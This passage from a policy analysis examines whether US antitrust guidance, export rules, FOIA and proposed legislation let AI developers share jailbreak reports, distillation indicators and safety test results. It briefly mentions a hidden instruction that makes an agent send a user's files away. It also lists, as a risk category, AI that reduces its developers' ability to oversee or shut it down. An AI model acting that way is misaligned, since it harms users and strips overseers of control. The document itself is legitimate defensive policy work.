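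BIS has solved a problem like this before. After it put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, some American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended because they weren't sure what they could say there. In June 2020 BIS issued a rule that let them release certain technology to Huawei to develop standards. The companies lost about a year of full participation, but the case shows that BIS will permit a specific kind of technical conversation in writing, even one that includes a company on the Entity List.

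### Comparing the instruments

A developer or the FMF can request some kinds of guidance, and the agencies can issue others on their own initiative.

| Instrument | Speed | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement by the Justice Department and the FTC | Weeks in an emergency; otherwise months or years | The whole industry | States how both agencies intend to enforce the law; they can withdraw it |
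| Justice Department business review letter | Often months | One proposed arrangement | States the department's present intention; it can still sue later |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | One proposed course of action | An opinion from the Commission gives the requester some protection; one from its staff gives less |
| BIS advisory opinion | 30 days under BIS's rules, though hard questions can take longer | The facts in one request | States how BIS reads its rules; BIS can change its reading |
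| BIS answers to frequently asked questions | As fast as BIS can agree on the answers | Everyone who faces the same question | Explains the rules without changing them |
| New BIS license exception | Months to years | Everyone who meets its conditions | Part of the regulations; an export that meets its terms needs no license |

A joint statement has the best combination of speed and reach for antitrust questions. The law firm Pillsbury notes a precedent for a statement limited to a single topic. In March 2020, within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency, the agencies issued a joint statement on COVID-19 and promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The same promise for AI security would address one of the main complaints about individual letters, which is that they take too long, since a distillation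 campaign can be over before the agencies finish an ordinary review.

A business review letter would be better suited to covering the FMF's exchange as a whole than to covering a single warning. The FMF could describe its categories, its nine permitted purposes and the staff who receive reports, then ask about adding distillation indicators. Once the department approved the arrangement, members would not need a new letter for each campaign. No business review letter about sharing AI security information appears to exist yet.

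The procedure is public, which is a drawback for security work. In the EPRI letter, the Justice Department explained that the request and the department's reply would become public immediately, and the supporting data within 30 days unless EPRI asked to withhold part of it. A request about distillation that described how companies recognize the accounts would be useful to the people operating them. The FMF would have to put those details in a confidential attachment and persuade the department not to release them. An unfavorable answer would also be public, and plaintiffs could quote it.

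The FTC's procedure has one advantage over the Justice Department's. Under FTC rules, if the Commission itself gives an opinion and later changes its mind, it will not proceed against a requester who disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. An opinion from the FTC's staff is easier to get but does not give that assurance. In 2013 the staff told a group of money transmitters that their proposed information exchange was unlikely to harm competition and might help protect consumers.

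Advisory opinions from BIS have proved less dependable. BIS had said in three opinions that remote use of software is not an export, yet the June 2026 order restricted remote access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not requested those opinions, but a company lawyer who saw this happen will still want a license exception for anything important. Exceptions can be slow, however, and License Exception ACE took effect nearly seven years after BIS proposed its first version of the hacking rules.

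The best first step would probably be a joint antitrust statement and a set of answers from BIS, published on the same day and using the same examples. Each agency would interpret only its own law and could do so without Congress. The White House gave them a reason to act in an April memo on distillation, in which Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, promised to help companies "better coordinate against such attacks".

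Political suspicion of the developers may have delayed written guidance. The administration's "moat-digging" remark, reported by Law360, and Ferguson's doubts about the companies' sincerity were both about the request for permission for a joint slowdown. Officials can reject that request and still confirm that developers may send each other jailbreaks. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that the agencies could update their guidance without legislation to signal that they will judge safety collaborations under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies less than an explicit list of safe exchanges, because a case under the rule of reason can take years.

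### Guidance or an exemption

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the panel and quoted seven answers without naming the experts or saying how many there were, so the poll doesn't measure how common these views are among antitrust experts. Of the seven, four favored guidance, two wanted no exemption and did not ask for guidance, and one thought companies need either guidance or an exemption for any explicit coordination.

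One of the experts thought a business review letter "well suited to the issue". Another hoped agencies would promptly answer requests for letters and opinions, since the answers would set limits as well as reassure companies. A third preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law that technology has made obsolete. This flexibility also creates a risk, as the withdrawal of December 2024 showed. A company could spend a year building an exchange around a policy statement that a new administration then cancels.

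Anyone who thinks guidance is enough for agreements to slow AI development would presumably think it is enough for sharing jailbreak reports too. But one respondent wished for more confidence in today's agencies, and the quality of guidance depends on the officials who write and apply it.

The main objection to relying on guidance is that it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Just Security calls guidance a good first step but not enough. Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill therefore want Congress to do for AI security roughly what the 2015 Act did for ordinary cybersecurity.

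How much an official statement would help depends on the information being shared. A customer who sued over the sharing of jailbreak prompts would have a weak case anyway, so it is mostly lawyers' caution that holds companies back, and an official statement could change their advice. A judge deciding early on whether such a suit was plausible might also give some weight to a statement that encouraged the exchange. A plaintiff would have a stronger case over an unreleased test score, and a sensible lawyer would worry about triple damages even if the agencies had approved the exchange.

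The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces that worry for some projects. Companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case over what they disclosed. According to Just Security, the law will generally not help AI security teams, because fast, informal contact between researchers doesn't fit a formal venture. But the FMF's exchange is already based on a signed agreement, so it may be a better candidate than informal calls between engineers. It would have to disclose its members and general aims, most of which are already public.

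### What happens to information that companies give the government

Meserole also asked for clarity about when sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies could become public. This would usually happen through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. A developer that reports an unfixed jailbreak to the Commerce Department's testing center would want to be sure that a competitor or an attacker couldn't get the report with a FOIA request.

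The most relevant exemption in the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that it applies at least when the owner keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. An agency can remove that doubt by promising in writing, in advance, to keep certain kinds of reports confidential.

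A flaw in a product that the reporting company sells is very likely commercial information. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 would have been a harder case, because Amazon had found the flaw in Anthropic's product and the two companies might have wanted different parts kept secret. A list of distillation accounts could include a reseller that a developer wrongly suspected. FOIA's personal privacy exemptions protect only individuals, so an agency would have to rely on the commercial exemption to withhold the reseller's name.

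Protecting a developer's report from FOIA would not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy, or limit what officials do with the report. After the June 2026 order, a developer may worry less about a journalist reading its report than about the Commerce Department using it to restrict a model. Meserole testified a week before the order and asked only about public disclosure, but guidance written now would also have to cover use inside the government.

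Officials could name the agencies that may see a voluntary report, say whether officials may pass a warning to other affected developers, and promise to contact the company before acting on its report, except in an emergency. They can't reasonably promise to ignore evidence that a model is dangerous. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, started without published confidentiality rules and would be a natural place to set out such terms.

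## Protection by statute: the 2015 Act and the 2026 bill on AI

Antitrust agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress can stop customers and state attorneys general from winning a case. Congress did this for ordinary cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the Schiff-Banks bill of July 2026 would do something similar for AI.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act lets private entities exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat, without violating antitrust law. Private entities include companies and nonprofits but not foreign governments. Their purpose must be cybersecurity, but they don't have to go through a government agency.

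A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a way to defeat a security control, a software flaw that lets someone defeat one, or signs that someone is probing a network. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system. A rule that blocks a malicious address qualifies, but breaking into the attacker's computers does not. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

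The 2015 Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization or boycotts. It also does not let companies exchange prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning. This is a problem for AI developers because a list of accounts used for distillation may look like a customer list, and an unreleased test score reveals something about a company's plans.

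Unlike the agencies' 2014 statement, the Act binds courts. It overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorizes, and it requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that followed its rules. However, Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, and says its main benefit was to make the law clearer.

### How much AI security information the Act covers

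The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat centers on unauthorized efforts to harm a computer system or the information on it. Hackers who break into a developer's servers and copy a model's weights clearly violate the confidentiality of that information, so the developer can tell its rivals how the hackers got in, which addresses they used and what they took.

A jailbreak report is harder to classify. The Act protects information about ways to defeat a "security control", which means a safeguard for a computer system or its information. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger defeats such a control. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may not defeat one, because the model's refusal training protects the public and the computer system keeps working normally. A lawyer could argue that the prompt harms the system's integrity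 by making the model act against its developer's instructions. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious company might not want to be the first to try it in court.

Whether the Act covers a distillation campaign depends largely on how the operator got access. The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Fake identities, stolen payment cards and attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning go well beyond that. Someone who signs up under a real name, pays for a million ordinary answers and trains a model on them is much closer to the exclusion. Even if the Act covers the campaign, a plaintiff could argue that the companies exchanged customer lists.

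An unreleased model's score on a biology test falls outside the Act, since nobody has attacked a computer system.

Just Security's claim that the Act "does not cover the current set of risks" is therefore too broad. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share warnings about attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there was a good argument that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that Congress should add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

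### Lapses and extensions

The Act originally ran for ten years and expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, usually in government funding bills, and it has lapsed at least twice. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. On December 8 the House introduced another stopgap spending bill that includes an extension (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

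A long-term renewal of the Act has support from both parties and the White House. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it to 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted the same. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee and has insisted on adding a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media. Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, will probably take over the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

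Information that companies shared before a lapse keeps its protection. Companies that share during a lapse have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, unless Congress restores the protection retroactively.

The original Act's expiry provides a little evidence about how much legal protection affects sharing. A year later, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how companies shared information, but thought uncertainty about the law might have discouraged newcomers. This is one well-placed person's impression, and short-term renewals kept the Act in force for most of that year. Daniel's account suggests that companies already used to sharing keep doing so when their legal protection is uncertain. Most AI developers are new to this kind of exchange, so the uncertainty may affect them more.

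### Research ventures and defense agreements

Two other statutes offer some antitrust protection, but neither is well suited to urgent warnings.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. It also spares ventures triple damages if their members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days after signing their agreement.

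A joint laboratory for testing jailbreaks could probably qualify under the statute. A promise to delay commercial releases would be hard to describe as research. The statute also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It would not help an engineer who discovers a flaw and wants to warn a company outside the venture.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect much more than research. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense in civil and criminal antitrust cases. This is probably the only existing way AI developers could safely agree to delay their models without a government order.

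But the government has to start the process, and the Attorney General must find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after a national emergency was declared. Developers could prepare a standing agreement for distillation in advance, but an administration that has accused them of "moat-digging" seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

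### What the Schiff-Banks bill would protect

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* has two exemptions. One protects the exchange of information and assistance, and the other protects agreements to delay or limit AI. Both apply only to "covered artificial intelligence security risks", which the bill defines as the potential for AI to do any of six things:

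1. Be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained or deployed by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or by an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough that a significant effect on security or public health is reasonably likely.
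4. Substantially reduce the ability of its developers, users or the government to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
5. Improve itself or other AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a covered nation or an entity under its control.

The sharing exemption lets companies exchange information about these risks in good faith to identify, test, investigate or reduce them. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend engineers or computing power to another.

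Many jailbreaks would qualify under the bill because they could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, but one that only gets a model to write insults or reproduce song lyrics would not. Companies could still share it under ordinary antitrust law, but an engineer would have to know which reports need the bill's protection.

The bill's treatment of distillation has a gap that its supporters don't discuss. MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba are commercial companies, and an American developer may have no evidence that the Chinese government owns, controls or directs them. Without that evidence, the developer would have to show that a distillation campaign could lead to another listed danger, such as a freely available model that helps with cyberattacks, or argue that it shared the indicators to find out whether the Chinese government was involved. Both arguments are plausible, but Congress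 could avoid the problem by extending the bill to companies based in a covered nation.

An unreleased model's score on a bioweapons test would also qualify. The 2015 Act lists conduct that its sharing exemption does not permit. The bill copies most of that list but leaves out customer lists and future competitive planning. Senator Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes the bill as tracking the 2015 Act, but the bill allows considerably more on these two points.

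| Information | 2015 Act, while in force | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a break-in to steal weights | Covered | Covered if the theft could lead to a listed danger |
| Jailbreak report (item 1) | Clearly covered only if the jailbreak threatens a computer system or its information | Covered if the jailbreak could lead to a listed danger |
| Distillation indicators (item 2) | Arguable for fraudulent access, but not for customer lists | Covered if a covered nation is involved or another listed danger could follow |
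| Unreleased test score (item 3) | Not covered | Covered if the test concerns a listed danger |
| Exploit code (item 4) | Probably covered | Covered if it helps address a listed danger |
| Model weights (item 4) | Rarely covered | Covered if another company needs them to address a listed danger |

A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If it breaks this rule, it loses its exemption, but the sender apparently keeps its protection if it acted in good faith. The FMF's list of permitted purposes would be a good start on these controls, though members would also have to enforce it internally.

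### Coordinated delay

The second exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before they begin, they must notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department doesn't have to approve the agreement, and the bill sets no waiting period, so developers could stop training together as soon as they had sent the notice. The bill also sets no maximum length for the delay.

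The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late. It could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction to stop the conduct, and to argue for one. Companies might welcome that limit after the June export order, because it appears to prevent the department from passing the notice to BIS as grounds for restricting a model.

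Just Security gives two main reasons for allowing joint delays. First, if several companies have similar models, limiting one model to trusted partners does little to stop distillation while the others are on sale. Second, companies might want to give the government more than the 30 days of testing that the June executive order suggests, but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. In both cases, whether a delay is worthwhile for one company depends on what the others do, and ordinary antitrust law is strictest on agreements that solve such a problem by limiting output.

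The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove good faith and a security purpose, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. For example, five companies might honestly believe that a nine-month delay slightly reduces a biological risk, even though it deprives hospitals of a much better diagnostic tool. If the companies prove their purpose and the delay doesn't increase the listed risks, the bill gives the Attorney General no way to stop it.

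An earlier version, Representative Bob Latta's June 2026 proposal (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), gave the government more power. It required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could seek an injunction against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they had acted in good faith. It protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreement itself.

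Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an intermediate version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, dropped the notice to the FTC but kept Latta's narrower description of the delay exemption. The July 23 bill also names distillation as part of the first risk it lists, which neither earlier version did.

### When a security measure also protects revenue

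The exemptions in the 2015 Act and the 2026 bill both require an "exclusive purpose". The bill relaxes this requirement by allowing an "insubstantial part" of the companies' action to serve other purposes, but stopping distillation protects a developer's sales as well as national security, and the commercial purpose may be more than insubstantial.

Suppose five developers exchange indicators of a Chinese campaign, and each then decides alone to cut off the reseller that supplied the accounts. The reseller sues, and its lawyers find an email in one developer's files estimating that the campaign will cost that developer $200 million in lost customers. The reseller argues that protecting revenue was a substantial purpose, so the exemption doesn't apply.

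The result may depend on how a court measures a "part" of an action. The court might examine what the companies exchanged. If 3,900 of 4,000 listed accounts belonged to the Chinese campaign and 100 belonged to an American startup that the companies simply disliked, the improper part might be small enough. The court might instead examine the companies' motives, which would make the email much more damaging. The intermediate version referred to part of the "information or assistance", which fits the first approach better. The bill now refers to part of "the relevant action", which could mean either.

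The developers probably have the better argument. Congress would be naming distillation as a security risk knowing that any successful defense against it protects revenue. If protecting revenue disqualified a company, the exemption would almost never apply to distillation. The argument is weaker for a coordinated delay, since the bill doesn't single out delays that protect the leading companies' market position. Such a delay would give developers that are behind time to catch up and let those that are ahead keep their lead.

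Congress could settle the question by adding that a company keeps the exemption even if it gains an incidental commercial benefit. The company could still lose its protection if it chose which accounts to report based on how much business it might win.

### What an affirmative defense is worth

An affirmative defense lets a defendant win even if the plaintiff proves its case. Under the bill, a company that claims an exemption must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, and it can do so only after someone has sued.

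A judge can sometimes dismiss a case at the start because the plaintiff's own complaint establishes the defense. That might happen if a customer alleged only that developers exchanged jailbreak prompts. A sensible plaintiff would instead allege that security was a pretext. Good faith and purpose are questions of fact, so the plaintiff's lawyers could then demand internal emails and question engineers under oath before the judge decided.

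The defense would do more to reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit than the cost of fighting one. If it succeeded in nine out of ten cases, a developer with the earlier example's 1% chance of owing $1.5 billion would face an expected loss of $1.5 million instead of $15 million. A 5% chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $20 million to defend would add $1 million in expected legal fees, which the defense may not reduce much. Plaintiffs with weak cases might not sue, or might settle for less.

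Just Security defends placing the burden of proof on the company as one of the safeguards against abuse. This is fair because the company knows why it shared something, while a plaintiff has to find out. Companies would have to record their purpose each time they shared something, though an extra line on a standard form would probably be enough for most jailbreak reports.

Congress could give ordinary warnings more protection without weakening the rules on joint delays. For instance, it could keep the affirmative defense for delays but require anyone who sues over an exchange of information to allege specific facts that suggest a commercial purpose. A judge could then dismiss a suit over a plain jailbreak report before the companies had to search their files for evidence.

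State law is another weak point. The bill uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state antitrust laws only if they are consistent with federal law. It adds that they are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law does conflict, so the exemption doesn't cover it. The companies would answer that a state can't punish conduct that Congress has chosen to protect. The 2015 Act avoids much of this argument by expressly overriding state restrictions, but the bill has no such provision.

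### Why the ban on boycotts covers only sharing

Under the bill, the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The exemption for delaying releases has no such limit. Senator Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), nevertheless describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting the first four practices. The announcement doesn't mention exchanges of price or cost information, and its list of key provisions leaves out delaying releases.

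An agreement to keep a model from certain customers can look like a boycott, and an agreement on who may release what, and when, can look like dividing a market. The drafters may have worried that if the bill withheld protection from boycotts and market division, a court might conclude that it had taken back the permission to delay. Supporters can also point out that companies must still prove that their purpose is solely security, and a promise to raise prices during a delay would fail that test.

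The difference could matter for distillation. If five developers agreed to refuse the same reseller, the sharing exemption would not protect them, because their agreement would be a boycott. They might instead notify the Justice Department that they were limiting the "use" of AI to reduce the risk of distillation, and claim the delay exemption. The reseller would argue that the delay exemption covers restrictions on AI systems and doesn't let companies avoid the ban on boycotts. The bill's wording slightly favors the developers, since limiting who may use a model is a common way to limit its use.

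Some joint blocking may be justified, especially if an operator moves to a different developer whenever its accounts are closed. But a company on the list could lose access to every leading model because of secret evidence, and the bill gives it no right to see that evidence or appeal. Congress could allow joint blocking while requiring the companies to notify the customer and have someone independent review the decision. It could also apply the bans on price-fixing and exchanging price information to the delay exemption, because companies don't need to discuss prices to agree on a delay.

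### Support, opposition and status

Supporters of the bill include Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the conservative America First Policy Institute and Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share warnings. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers the sponsors named. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Gail Slater's support carries some weight because in 2025 she led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforces the laws the bill would limit. She acknowledged that sharing between rivals can harm competition but called the exemption "well crafted to minimize this concern".

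The best-known critics, such as Hanley and Rao, have mostly attacked the AI companies' later request for a broad exemption. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a "one-size statutory exemption" was unlikely to produce a coherent result that helped competition. These objections apply to the bill's delay exemption, which would permit much of what the companies later asked for. They are much weaker as objections to sharing jailbreak reports.

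Members of Congress introduced the bill in both chambers on July 23, 2026, as S. 5105 and H.R. 9914. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee that day, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

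The defense bill offers another route. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the exemption will survive. The debate over pacing that began in September has probably made the delay provision harder to pass, so the sponsors may do better to offer the sharing exemption alone.

### No relief from export controls

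The Schiff-Banks bill protects companies only from antitrust law. Its text doesn't mention the EAR, BIS or deemed exports, so developers would still need the same export licenses. Lending staff, which the bill protects as "assistance", could require a license if those staff explain controlled technology to foreign colleagues.

The 2015 Act is broader in this respect because it authorizes companies to share threat indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A lawyer could argue that this wording overrides export controls as well as privacy statutes such as the Stored Communications Act. No court appears to have decided the question for export controls, and few companies would want to test the argument by sending controlled attack code abroad.

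Copying that phrase into the AI bill would go too far, because the bill covers technology for biological and nuclear weapons as well as ordinary warnings about hackers. Congress could instead give BIS a deadline to write a narrow license exception.
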